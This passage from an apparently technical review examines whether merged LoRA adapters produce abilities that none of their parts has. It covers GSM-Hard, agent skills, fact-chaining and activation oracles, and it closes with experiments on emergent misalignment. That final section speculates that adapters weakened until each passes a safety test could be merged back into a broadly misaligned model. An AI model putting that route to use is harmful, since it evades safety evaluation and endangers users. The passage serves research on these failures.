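$$\text{new successes} \ge |M| - |A| - |B| + |A \cap B|$$

The percentages on GSM-Hard correspond to about 187 questions solved by the mathematics model, 106 by the code model and 278 by the merged model. The minimum number of questions that only the merged model solved is therefore about 15 less than the number that both the mathematics and code models solved.

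| Questions that both parts solve | Questions that the parts cover | Minimum number of new successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 293 | 0 |
| 15 | 278 | 0 |
| 50 | 243 | 35 |
| 78 | 215 | 63 |
| 106 | 187 | 91 |

If both parts kept all 78 of the base model's successes, at least 63 of the merged model's successes (4.8% of the test) are new. Under this assumption, the minimum equals the interaction. Without it, the parts could share anywhere from 0 to 106 successes. If they shared none, together they would cover 22.2% of the test, more than the merged model's 21.1%, and the merged model might have solved nothing new.

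An overlap of zero is unlikely, though. If the two adapters' successes were statistically independent, they would share about 15 questions, the overlap at which the bound reaches zero. Problems that are easy for one adapter tend to be easy for the other, so the real overlap is probably larger, and some of the merged model's successes are probably new. The individual answers would be needed to count them and to check that the base model failed on them too, as the strict definition requires. The bound does not exclude questions that the base model solved but both adapters got wrong.

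### Answer format as a rival explanation

On GSM-Hard, an answer counts only if the program runs and returns the right number, so a model that reasons correctly but answers in prose scores zero. The merged models wrote code more than 99% of the time. The jointly trained model sometimes did not, even though its prompt included worked examples of code. Prabhakar and colleagues do not report the most important rate, that of the mathematics adapter.

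If the mathematics adapter wrote working code for two-thirds of the questions, and was as accurate on those as the merged model was on the whole test, it would score about 14.1%, almost exactly its actual score. In that case, the code adapter would have done little more than make the merged model answer consistently in Python. The merged model's extra successes would still count as new behaviour under identical prompts and scoring, but a stricter prompt might have produced them from the mathematics adapter alone.

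In another experiment, Prabhakar and colleagues merged an adapter trained on biology textbooks with one trained on reading comprehension, then tested the result on biomedical questions about short passages. By F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, the merge scored 0.028, the lowest of the seven models compared, while the reading adapter alone scored 0.047. When GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, the merge came first. Prabhakar and colleagues trust the GPT-4 comparison more because the reference answers are long and sometimes contain details that the passage lacks. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a combined skill comes only from the GPT-4 comparison.

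### Combining languages, and combining text with images

In a slightly earlier experiment, which Prabhakar and colleagues cite as close to their own, Akiba and colleagues merged models specialised in Japanese and in mathematics to solve word problems written in Japanese. They found the merge with an evolutionary search, which tries many candidates, keeps the better ones and varies them. The search adjusted each model's share in every layer, as well as which layers an input passes through and in what order. The task is a natural test of new behaviour because one model can lack the language and the other the mathematics. However, it is only one task, and a search that scores candidates on examples of the target task adds information that neither model had.

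Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempt this kind of combination more systematically in *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection*. They merge a specialised text model into the language component of a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Their stated aim is to produce an ability that neither parent model has, such as solving a geometry problem from a diagram.

Combining languages worked moderately well. Merging a Japanese text model into a vision model by task arithmetic raised the vision model's score on JMMMU, a Japanese test of questions about images, from 36.4 to 42.1. On a similar Chinese test, the best of nine merging methods raised the score from 22.6 to 28.5. Results in mathematics were less reliable. Merging raised scores on the mathematical questions of one visual test by about one point on average, and on another test half of the 18 merged models scored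 below the original vision model.

The largest gains were in following instructions. A raw version of the vision model Idefics2 scored 9.8 on MIA-Bench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions about an image. After merging with an instruction-following text model, it scored 75.9, compared with 56.4 for the version given ordinary fine-tuning. Because the jump is so large, it is more likely that the raw model could already make out much of what was in the images but did not answer in the way the test requires than that merging gave it a new visual ability.

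Xu and colleagues compare the merged scores only with those of the vision model. The text model's score without images belongs in the comparison too, because although that model cannot process images, it may still answer some questions correctly from their wording or by guessing among the options.

### An agent with two skills

An agent is a language model that acts step by step in an environment. *LatentSkill* (2026) describes a network that converts written instructions for a skill into a LoRA adapter, so that the agent no longer needs the instructions in its prompt. One experiment merged two such adapters in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. The "Look" skill covers examining an object under a lamp, and the "Pick" skill covers finding objects and putting them somewhere.

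Of the 31 Look episodes, the Look adapter completed 21, the Pick adapter 19 and the plain sum of the two adapters 20. A more careful merge completed 25, including all 21 that the Look adapter completed. This merge split each skill's instructions into components, generated an adapter for each component, and added the adapters for components shared by both skills (general advice and warnings about common mistakes) only once.

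Four episodes are very few. If gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. The totals also don't show whether the Pick adapter had completed those four episodes by itself. The base model completed 16 of the 31, so the interaction is 25 − 21 − 19 + 16, or one episode.

A single adapter may do nearly as well. The main results of *LatentSkill* include success rates on Look tasks that correspond to 24 of 31 episodes, apparently with the Look skill alone. The same adapter completed only 21 in the merging experiment, possibly because of the strength at which it was applied. Average success in ALFWorld peaked at a strength of 0.5 or 0.6 and fell at 1.2 to 23% in familiar rooms and 8% in unfamiliar ones. Adding two adapters with shared components pushes the agent towards excessive strength, and including the shared components only once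 avoids this. The careful merge may therefore have succeeded partly because it kept the strength closer to the best level.

### Questions that every starting model failed

A direct way to look for new successes is to take the questions that every starting model failed and count how many the final model solves. Wang, Guo and colleagues did this for their method, MERGEvolve, in *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026). MERGEvolve builds on earlier search methods such as Model Swarms (2024), which moves each fine-tuned model's weights towards the best weights found so far and away from the worst.

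Wang and colleagues started with ten LoRA adapters, trained on different kinds of data from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. MERGEvolve first merges the adapters. It then makes ten noisy copies of the merged model, scores them on 200 questions from the target task and shifts the weights towards the noise that scored best, repeating this for ten rounds. On the questions that all ten adapters had failed, the final model had the following success rates, which can be set beside what blind guessing would give:

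| Test | Type of answer | Solved by the final model | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science) | choice of four | 13.95% | 25% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | choice of four | 9.46% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | choice of up to ten | 7.81% | about 10% |
| DROP (reading and counting) | written, exact match | 6.32% | near zero |
| MATH (competition problems) | written | 2.26% | near zero |

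On all three multiple-choice tests, the final model scored below random guessing on these questions. It may still have learned something, because the set contains only questions that ten related models got wrong, and a closely related model tends to repeat their mistakes. But a model can also score above zero by switching answers at random. If all ten adapters chose the same wrong option on a four-option question, a random switch to another option is right one time in three. Random switching on 42% of the ARC-C questions would then give the reported 13.95%. Wang and colleagues interpret the rates as novel capabilities, but for multiple-choice questions the rates cannot show this without a comparison to random switching.

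The overall MMLU results suggest that the final model solved many questions that the best single adapter missed, but lost nearly as many that the adapter had solved. The final model scored 53.53% on 1,000 questions and the adapter scored 52.90%, so the gains outnumbered the losses by about six questions.

The scoring adds further doubt. Wang and colleagues say they measure accuracy on the three multiple-choice tests, but not how they score an answer that names no option. Some of their comparison models score far below chance on MMLU, with 19.5% for a TIES merge and 13.6% for a jointly trained adapter. A model that always named one of the four options would rarely score so low on 1,000 questions, even if it knew nothing, so unreadable answers probably count as wrong. A question could then be counted as a universal failure even though an adapter knew the answer but didn't state it properly.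 The written tests are harder to pass by guessing, but exact matching on DROP is also sensitive to wording. Wang and colleagues also don't give the size of the sets, so a rate of 13.95% could mean 6 questions out of 43, 12 out of 86 or 18 out of 129.

The base model is missing too. The set contains questions that all ten adapters failed, whether or not Gemma 2 2B itself can answer them, and the final model may have stayed close to Gemma. The stated coefficient for the merging step is 0.00001, which, taken literally, would make the starting point practically identical to the base model. (The accompanying proof assumes a coefficient equal to the number of adapters, so the setting that Wang and colleagues actually used is unclear.)

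Even with these gaps filled, MERGEvolve could not isolate the effect of merging, because the noise search follows the merge and uses scored examples of the target task. When Wang and colleagues started the search from the best single adapter instead, the final score fell from 37.0 to 29.8 on DROP and from 15.45 to 12.9 on MATH. The starting point therefore affects overall scores, but they do not report how many universally failed questions the single-adapter version solved.

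### Luck over repeated tries

Random sampling can make a merged model appear to solve questions that its parts cannot. If two parts each solve a question 20% of the time, both will fail on a single try 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. A merged model with the same 20% success rate is no better than its parts, but it will succeed where both failed in 0.64 × 0.2 = 12.8% of comparisons. On 100 such questions, a tester would find about 13 apparently new successes.

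The problem is worst for questions of moderate difficulty. If all three models have the same solve rate $p$, the chance of a false discovery is $p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at almost 15% when $p$ is one-third. At a solve rate of 20%, testing the base model as well lowers the chance from about 13% to about 10%. Repeating the tests on the parts helps much more. If two parts each have a solve rate of 20% and get ten tries, both fail every time in only about 1% of cases.

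A few repeats are not enough to show that a part cannot solve a question. If a part fails all four of its tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its highest-scoring word, removes the randomness of sampling, but borderline answers remain sensitive to small changes in the weights. When two continuations score almost the same, practically any change to the weights, including a merge, can switch which one the model picks. A suitable comparison is to add random noise to each part, equal in size to the change made by merging, and count how many problems the noisy copies solve that all the original parts failed.

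### Merging random changes to a model

In *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of experts found by adding random noise to a model. The work builds on "neural thickets", the finding that many small random changes to a trained model happen to improve it at some task. The researchers made 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, scored them on several tasks and treated the best copies for each task as its experts.

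They published counts of individual successes for one pair of Qwen2.5-3B experts, one for GSM8K and one for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. All models used greedy decoding. Of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, the base model solved 1,034, the GSM8K expert 1,061 and the merged model 1,134. The merged model solved 58 questions that both the base model and the GSM8K expert had missed, and it missed 18 that both had solved.

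This is better evidence than any total, but the comparison leaves out the programming expert, which may have solved some or all of the 58 questions. Ji and colleagues warn that the counts do not establish "a capability absent from both constituent experts". Their worked examples have the same limitation, since they show the base model and only one of the two experts.

The run is also unusual. Ji and colleagues used merge coefficients of 0.75 and 0.50, which were not among the five combinations in their main experiments, and the merged model gained 7.6 points on GSM8K over the base model. The main experiments covered 525 combinations of model, task pair and random pool. Their average gain across the two tasks was 1.57 points, and 17% of the selected models were worse than the base model on at least one task.

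The counts can be used to check the no-loss assumption behind the GSM-Hard result. The merged model failed 59 questions that the base model had solved. The GSM8K expert solved 18 of these and failed the other 41. The expert and the merged model therefore share at most 1,043 successes, so the merged model solved at least 91 questions that the expert failed. The base model also failed 58 of those, so it solved at least 33 of them. Adding the 41, the expert lost at least 74 of the base model's successes, even though it solved 27 more questions overall. The expert was a randomly altered model rather than a LoRA adapter trained on mathematics, but its results show that a part can gain on a test and still lose many questions that the base model solved.

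### Combined knowledge or a repaired fault

A merged model can solve a problem that its parts did not in two ways. It may combine knowledge, with each part supplying something the other lacks, or it may repair a fault that stopped one part from giving an answer it already had everything it needed to give. Both fit the definition of new behaviour, but only combined knowledge suggests that merging can take a system beyond what its parts already contain.

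The merges of random experts look much more like repair. Random noise doesn't teach a model arithmetic, and selecting the copies that happen to score best on a few hundred questions adds very little information. In one example from Ji and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and its GSM8K expert both incorrectly answered 85 when solving 45 = 2x − 5, while the merged model correctly answered 25. The other expert in the merge was selected for putting the sentences of a story in order. It is hard to see what knowledge it could have contributed to solving a linear equation, and the base model had almost certainly learned how to solve one already.

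A fault is easier to identify in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which combines a mathematics specialist and a code specialist that both descend from Olmo 3 7B. Yang and colleagues calculated new weights for each layer instead of adding the task vectors. The new weights are those that best reproduce each specialist's output on the inputs the layer receives while that specialist reads its own answers.

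In some answers, the mathematics specialist began to repeat itself and continued up to the length limit. These answers were few, but so long that they made up a large share of the text Yang and colleagues used to calculate the merge. They identified the loops by compressing the end of each answer, since repetitive text shrinks far more than ordinary reasoning. With the loops included, the fused model did no better than task arithmetic on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. Removing the loops brought it level with the mathematics specialist when both ran at the same numerical precision.

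The fused model solved one geometry problem in three of four tries, while the mathematics specialist failed all four. Two stalactites of lengths 16 and 36 hang from the ceiling of a cave, two stalagmites of heights 25 and 49 rise from the floor, and the four tips form a square. The task is to find the height of the cave. The diagonals of a square share a midpoint, so the point midway between the stalactite tips, 26 below the ceiling, is also midway between the stalagmite tips, 37 above the floor. The height is therefore 63. In the published example, the specialist reached a contradiction, began repeating a sentence and answered 61.

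The solution requires no programming. The simplest explanation, which Yang and colleagues also give, is that the merged model kept the specialist's mathematical ability but lost its tendency to get stuck. The evidence for even this explanation is thin. If the two models were equally good, a result of three successes out of four against none out of four would occur by chance about one time in 14, and Yang and colleagues chose the problem as an illustration. Their side-by-side comparison also leaves out the code specialist.

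The fused model averaged 61.1% over seven tests of mathematics and code, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the code specialist. But it beat the better specialist on only one of the seven tests, by 0.7 points. Its average is higher because it is nearly as good as each specialist in that specialist's own field, so Yang and colleagues have mainly shown that one model can have both sets of skills.

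Replacing the code specialist with something else can show whether the merge repaired the mathematics specialist or combined the two models' knowledge. If merging the mathematics specialist with an unrelated model, weakening its task vector or simply stopping it from looping also lets it solve the cave problem, then the code specialist's knowledge was not necessary. For a Japanese word problem, the evidence for combination would be strong if the mathematics model solved the problem in English, the Japanese model restated it correctly, and only the merged model solved it in Japanese.

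GSM-Hard remains the best candidate for combined knowledge among these experiments, because the task plausibly needs both skills and the interaction is well above zero. The case would be much stronger if we also knew how often the mathematics adapter alone writes a program that runs, and what it scores when merged with an adapter unrelated to code. Whether gains like this one extend to new forms of problem is in dispute.

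## Experiments in which the expected combination did not appear

It is difficult to tell what each adapter contributed on GSM-Hard, because the base model could already do some mathematics and programming. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, avoided this problem by using invented facts. They trained one LoRA adapter on who is married to whom and another on who lives where, then combined the two and asked where somebody's spouse lives. Neither adapter holds both facts, so a correct answer has to come from the combination or a lucky guess. Accuracy stayed below 10% on all six language models they tested.

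### Two facts in two adapters

Chen and colleagues built three datasets, each with 100 chains of the form "A is married to B, and B lives in C". The first uses invented names and cities (Narik is married to Frosk, who lives in Zint). The second uses invented names and real cities. The third uses real names and cities in false combinations (Barack Obama is married to Madonna, who lives in Mumbai). Each statement had 50 phrasings, and they kept a few of these for testing. The models ranged from Qwen2.5-3B to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

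The two adapters were combined either by uniform averaging, which produces a fixed merge, or by Arrow, a form of routing that gives more weight to the adapter that better matches the current input. On the dataset with real names and cities, the combined adapters answered 2.9–7.8% of the questions with uniform averaging and 1–8.8% with Arrow, even though the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

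An adapter trained directly on the chained answers scored 100% by itself. When Chen and colleagues averaged it with the two single-fact adapters, accuracy on the same dataset fell to between 10.8% and 56.9%, depending on the model. Averaging can therefore suppress an ability that one adapter has in full. One reason may be that their formula averages the thin matrices before multiplying them, which adds cross products and leaves each adapter at a ninth of its strength. Arrow kept most of the ability, scoring 73.5–100%.

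The tables don't show whether the averaged models could still answer the single-step questions. If a merged model had lost the facts about who is married to whom, it would fail the chained question whether or not it could chain facts.

### The one-layer theorem

Chen and colleagues also prove, for a much simplified network, that adding the two adapters cannot chain the facts. Fixed random weights turn a prompt into a long list of numbers, its features $\phi$, and a trainable matrix $W$ turns the features into a score for each possible answer. The network has only one layer, so it looks up an answer in a single step.

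Suppose the base model has $y_0$ as X's spouse, and adapter 1 has to change this to $y$. Let $i_y$ be the list of scores with a 1 for $y$ and a 0 for everything else, and let $\phi_1$ be the features of the prompt about X's spouse. The smallest change to $W$ that does the job is

$$\Delta W_1 = \frac{(i_y - i_{y_0})\,\phi_1^\top}{\|\phi_1\|^2}$$

Multiplying this by $\phi_1$ gives exactly $i_y - i_{y_0}$, which replaces the old spouse with the new one. On any other prompt, the adapter makes the same replacement at a reduced strength, proportional to the overlap between that prompt's features and $\phi_1$. Adapter 2 changes $y$'s home from $z_0$ to $z$ in the same way. Its trigger is $\phi_2$, the features of the prompt about where $y$ lives.

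Now let $\phi_q$ be the features of the chained question about where X's spouse lives. The summed adapters contribute

$$(\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2)\,\phi_q = a\,(i_y - i_{y_0}) + b\,(i_z - i_{z_0}),\qquad a = \frac{\phi_1^\top\phi_q}{\|\phi_1\|^2},\quad b = \frac{\phi_2^\top\phi_q}{\|\phi_2\|^2}$$

The right answer is the city $z$ alone, but the adapters raise the scores of both the spouse and the city, so the network outputs a mixture of the answers to two different questions.

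For a very wide network whose input vectors have equal lengths and unrelated directions, $a$ is about 0.41 and $b$ is about 0.57, so the city gets a bigger boost than the spouse. This doesn't show that the adapters have combined their facts. The chained question mentions X, marriage and residence but not $y$, so its overlap with $\phi_2$ comes entirely from the words about residence and would be just as large in a question about anybody else's spouse. If adapter 2 has also learned that V lives in W, both cities get the same boost whoever the question is about.

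This also explains why better merge coefficients would not help. Raising the coefficient of adapter 2 makes the merged model favour cities over spouses, but it can't make the model favour the right city over the wrong one. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to other linear merges, to Arrow and to larger collections of adapters.

The theorem is weaker evidence about merging than its wording suggests, because a network with one layer has no later stage in which to look up the second fact after finding the first. If a single adapter were trained on both facts, the smallest change that stores them would be the same sum, apart from a correction for the overlap between the two prompts, and would fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to one layer and rely on their experiments for deeper models.

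### One model with both facts fails too

Those experiments include an adapter trained on both kinds of fact, the joint-training comparison for this merge. This adapter scored between 0% and 10.9% across the three datasets and six models, so joint training also failed at what the merge could not do.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, had already found this failure in unmerged models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on invented facts about spouses and birthplaces. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and could chain them if they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

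A deep network can chain two facts internally only if it retrieves the first in an earlier layer than the second. Balesni and colleagues tried to ensure this by training the first kind of fact into the lower layers and the second into higher ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. The models succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document, and they could also chain an invented fact with one learned naturally in pre-training.

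Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes the failure to the way fine-tuning stores a fact. Fine-tuning a model on the fact that someone is now a citizen of Japan teaches it to produce "Japan" in the layers near its output, but hardly changes the middle layers, where it needs a representation of Japan to name that person's head of state. The evidence is that replacing the middle-layer state with the one the model has when it reads the word "Japan" raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on chained questions from 21–28% to about 54%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with its own knowledge. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, a 2025 analysis of small synthetic models, gives a compatible explanation, that training can fit the two facts with unrelated internal features, so the result of one lookup can't be used in the other.

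Shi also tried a training penalty that pulls the middle-layer state towards the right entity. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 62% and 71% on three models. Adapters trained with this penalty might chain their facts after a merge, because each would produce a middle-layer state that the other could use. Shi's tests don't show whether this would work, since the second fact came from the base model's knowledge instead of from another adapter.

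### Worked examples in both adapters

Most of the failure disappeared when Chen and colleagues changed the training data. They still trained each adapter on its own facts about real names, but added examples about invented people, which included single facts of both kinds and worked two-step answers. One worked answer says that Narik's spouse is Frosk and that Frosk's home is Zint, then concludes that the answer is Zint. With Arrow, accuracy on the chained questions about real names rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%.

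One adapter contained the fact about Obama's spouse but no information about where Madonna lives, and the other contained nothing about the marriage. The tables omit the single adapters' scores in this set-up, but either adapter would probably do little better than guessing a city. This experiment, from a position paper against recycling adapters, may be the clearest case of new behaviour so far, clearer than GSM-Hard, because each adapter lacks a fact that the answer requires.

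Chen and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the additional training. The table gives only Arrow's scores on questions about real names and cities.

| Additional training on invented people | Accuracy across six models |
|---|---|
| None | 1–8.8% |
| Single facts, and two-step questions with immediate answers | 1–11.8% |
| Single facts and worked answers, in the marriage adapter only | 8.8–12.7% |
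| Single facts and worked answers, in the residence adapter only | 10.8–35.3% |
| Worked answers without single facts, in both adapters | 40.2–87.3% |
| Worked answers and each adapter's own kind of fact | 27.5–89.9% |
| Worked answers for other pairs of relations | 43.1–92.2% |
| Single facts and worked answers, in both adapters | 73.5–95.1% |

Practice with two-step questions had almost no effect unless the steps were written out. This fits the findings of Balesni and colleagues, whose training data also included worked answers about other people. It also fits the theorem of Kumar and colleagues on adding log-probabilities, which covers skills that apply at different points in a text. Once the model writes down "Madonna", only a single-step question remains, which the residence adapter can answer.

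In the experiment with other pairs of relations, the marriage adapter was trained to find where somebody's spouse studies, and the residence adapter was trained to find where somebody's child lives. Neither was trained to find where a spouse lives. Accuracy was still at least 81.6% on five of the six models. Chen and colleagues conclude that combining adapters is ineffective for new tasks unless the fine-tuning data already represents those tasks. Their result supports a weaker condition, that both adapters must be able to write out this kind of reasoning.

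The most important limit on this success is that it needed routing. With the same training data, uniform averaging reached only 2–14.7%. This may be because averaging weakened both adapters, but the tables include no full-strength sum for comparison. Adapters confined to the attention layers scored only 6.9–33.3% under Arrow. When the roles of the names were reversed, with worked examples about real people and test questions about invented ones, the three ordinary Qwen2.5 models scored only 5.1–10.8%. The three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.2–64.7%, perhaps because they already tended to write out their reasoning.

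Using more adapters did not remove the need for two-step practice. Chen and colleagues trained five adapters on single relations and five more on pairs of relations, so the single facts and the two-step practice were in different adapters. On a pair left out of training, Arrow scored at most 21.1% and uniform averaging at most 2%.

### Harder mathematics problems and the reply to LoRA Soups

For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites 100 school word problems with new names and numbers. A harder version, GSM-P1, adds one condition to each problem, such as a price that changes after 25 minutes. GSM-P2 adds two. They trained one adapter on GSM-Symbolic and one on GSM-P1, then tested the combination on 100 problems from GSM-P2:

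| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 47% | 68% |
| Uniform averaging | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| Arrow | 9% | 19% | 27% |

With only 100 problems, the general-purpose model's gain is within the margin of error, but the two mathematics models' losses are far outside it. Chen and colleagues suggest that adapters trained on plain-language solutions suppressed the models' use of code for calculations. When they had GPT-4o classify the smaller mathematics model's answers, the share that used code fell from 12% to zero, and the share with calculation errors rose from 29% to 56%. The loss of code can explain at most 12 of the 23 problems lost with uniform averaging, and only if every answer that used code had been right before and was wrong afterwards.

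The table has no row for either adapter alone. Fine-tuning on plain-language solutions may have harmed the mathematics models before the combination, and the damage would then have carried over.

GSM-P2 is also an odd test of combination, because its two adapters do not have complementary skills, unlike those used for GSM-Hard. One was trained on problems with no added condition and the other on problems with one added condition, while the test problems have two. The combined model has to handle more of the same difficulty, which is closer to extrapolation than to joining two skills.

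*LoRA Soups* reported that merging mathematics and code adapters improved performance on GSM-Hard by more than the sum of their separate gains. Chen and colleagues point out that GSM-Hard mainly changes the numbers in a familiar form of question, and they expect such gains not to extend to problems with a new structure. Their point about GSM-Hard fairly limits what that result shows. But the failure on GSM-P2 is weak evidence for their wider claim, because it involved no pair of complementary skills.

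Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by applying the merge method of Prabhakar and colleagues to the marriage and residence adapters. Using LLaMA-7B, they learned the merge coefficients from half of the chained questions about real names and tested the merged model on the other half. It scored 21%, compared with 3% for uniform averaging, 3.9% for Arrow and 3.8% for TIES. They consider this suboptimal, but it is more than five times the other scores, and a handful of coefficients per layer can store few memorised answers. But the one-layer theorem shows how coefficients could steer a model towards naming cities in general, so some of the 21% may be guesses among the cities in the dataset.

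Changing the merge rule didn't help in a related experiment either. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) describes a system that stores each document in its own adapter and merges the adapters of the five documents retrieved for a question. The merge failed with plain averaging, concatenation, TIES and DARE, so the paper attributes the failure to combining independently trained adapters rather than to any particular merge rule.

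Chen and colleagues also replaced the plain-language solutions with reusable Python templates. GPT-4o wrote these from all three versions of each problem, including the target version, GSM-P2. Even so, with the smaller mathematics model, the best combination scored 20%, against 18% for the base model under the same prompt. With the larger model, every combination scored below the base model's 47%.

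### Reading a secret word

Joint training was no better than merging at chaining marriages and residences, but it was much better in another experiment. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied abilities and tendencies that fine-tuning produces without targeting them, which they call emergent. They report that merging preserves an emergent behaviour that both parts have, but cannot create one that is weak in both parts and strong only after joint training. They also report that if only one part has the behaviour, merging weakens it faster than the behaviour that part was trained for.

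The claim about creation rests on activation oracles. As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word piece. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an activation oracle as a copy of the model with a LoRA adapter that lets it answer ordinary questions about these activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder symbols followed by a question. At each placeholder, the researchers scale one of the recorded activations to the same length as the oracle's own internal state, then add it to that state.

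One of their tests uses models fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The researchers ask the model for the word, record its activations while it avoids answering, and ask the oracle what the word is. No oracle was trained on this task.

Zhou and Rodolà merged two released oracles for Qwen3-8B. One was trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive, and the other to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions. On a test of finding a secret word, neither parent scored above 9.5%. Merges with various rules and coefficients scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, while a jointly trained oracle scored 23.7%. The base model's score counts as zero because the test excludes prompts on which it already reveals the word. The interaction under joint training is therefore at least 4.7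 points (23.7 − 9.5 − 9.5 + 0), so the joint result is superadditive whatever the weaker parent scored.

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create such a capability, but their best merge, an equal mix of the two parents, scored 12.6%, at least 3.1 points above the better parent. If all the scores come from the 4,265 prompts used in a later part of the study, that gain is about four and a half standard errors. This figure overstates the gain's reliability, since many prompts share the same secret word and the 12.6% is the best result of several merges. The gain could still be a small case of new behaviour, but only comparing individual answers could confirm this. The merge's interaction is positive only if the weaker parent scored below about 3%.

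The joint oracle may have been trained on more data than its two parents combined. Zhou and Rodolà describe it as trained on the parents' tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues' main oracle was also trained to predict the words before or after a recorded activation. That task supplied 600,000 of about a million training examples, and adding it greatly improved performance on the secret-word test on Qwen3-8B. If Zhou and Rodolà used this oracle, its lead over the merges comes partly from data that neither parent was trained on. The right comparison would be an oracle trained only on the parents' 400,000 examples.

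### What a weighted merge can reach

Zhou and Rodolà explain the gap between merging and joint training by geometry. A weighted merge of two parents can only produce weight changes of the form $\alpha\,\Delta W_1 + \beta\,\Delta W_2$. Two arrows on a table can be stretched, reversed and added to reach any point on the tabletop, but no point above it. The joint oracle's weight change, $\Delta W_{\text{joint}}$, may lie partly above the table. To find out how much, they chose the coefficients that minimise

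$$\|\Delta W_{\text{joint}} - \alpha\,\Delta W_1 - \beta\,\Delta W_2\|^2$$

The projection is the closest point to the joint weight change that any choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can reach, and the residual is what remains. The projection accounts for 37% of the squared length of the joint weight change on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma 2 9B, leaving 63% and 70% in the residual. Giving each module of the network its own pair of coefficients raises the projection's share only to 40% and 33%. The two parents are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08 or less, so cancellation between them does not explain the residual.

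These percentages measure weights, which are only loosely connected with behaviour. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's skill at yes-or-no questions (after allowing for guessing), although it could reproduce at most 37% of the joint weight change. The projection found the secret word 9.7% of the time, while the equal mix found it 12.6% of the time, even though the equal mix is by definition no closer to the joint oracle. Training a second joint oracle on the same data from a different random seed would make the 63% shortfall easier to interpret. If each joint oracle also accounted for only about a third of the other's weight change, the shortfall would not be a sign of missing ability.

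(One of the reported figures is puzzling. The residual of a least-squares fit is always perpendicular to the vectors used in the fit, yet Zhou and Rodolà give a cosine of −0.43 between the residual and one parent on Qwen3-8B. They may have calculated this number from a different residual.)

Adding the pieces back together gives better evidence that the residual matters. Applied to the base model alone, the residual found no secret words at all. Added to the projection, it raised accuracy from 9.7% to 23.7%. With the base model at zero, the interaction between the two pieces is

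$$23.7 - 9.7 - 0 + 0 = 14.0 \text{ points}$$

Adding one weight change to another produced a large superadditive gain, which contradicts any general rule that adding weights cannot produce more than the pieces show separately. Testing the pieces alone could not have revealed this gain, since one of them looks useless. The residual isn't an ordinary part, though, because calculating it requires the jointly trained oracle. The experiment supports the conclusion that combining these two parents with these merging methods falls well short of joint training.

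Zhou and Rodolà also added the residual gradually. Accuracy rose almost linearly, staying within 1.4 points of a straight line. The second-order interaction formula predicts roughly this, since the interaction term is proportional to the residual's strength when the projection is fixed. A reachable-subspace argument therefore has to be about which directions the parents supply, not about a threshold that the merge narrowly misses.

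### Merging misaligned adapters

The other two outcomes come from adapters that Zhou and Rodolà took from a public set of misaligned models. One adapter learned to give bad medical advice and the other learned to give risky financial advice. Each has a version for Qwen2.5-14B and a version for Llama 3.1 8B. Both adapters also give harmful answers to general questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. A language model judged the answers, and a person who checked 62 of them agreed with it on 90%.

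When the medical and financial adapters were merged, the resulting model's broad misalignment was 83–96% of the weighted average of the two adapters' at every mixing ratio tested. An equal mix gave 95% on Qwen and 92% on Llama. The merged model's behaviour is not new, because both adapters were already broadly misaligned. When a harmless adapter replaced the financial one in an equal mix, only about 1% of the medical adapter's broad misalignment remained.

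Merging the medical adapter equally with a harmless one halves its strength and leaves almost no broad misalignment. Yet an equal merge of the medical and financial adapters is nearly as misaligned as either adapter alone. The two half-strength adapters probably push the model in a similar direction, so their effects add up, though the financial adapter may contribute more than half because its misalignment is harder to dilute. If the effects do add up, a developer who weakens several suspect adapters until each passes a safety test could still get a misaligned model by merging them. The experiment did not test this directly.

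Mixing a misaligned adapter with a harmless one reduced its broad misalignment more than its narrow harm. When the harmless adapter's share was 40%, the medical adapter on Qwen kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. In a separate run with fewer answers, the figures were 5% and 28%. Across four misaligned adapters and seven mixing ratios, significantly more of the narrow harm remained in 22 of 28 cases, and significantly more of the broad misalignment remained in none. Broad misalignment also fell more than narrow harm in tests on Llama that used a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter as partners.

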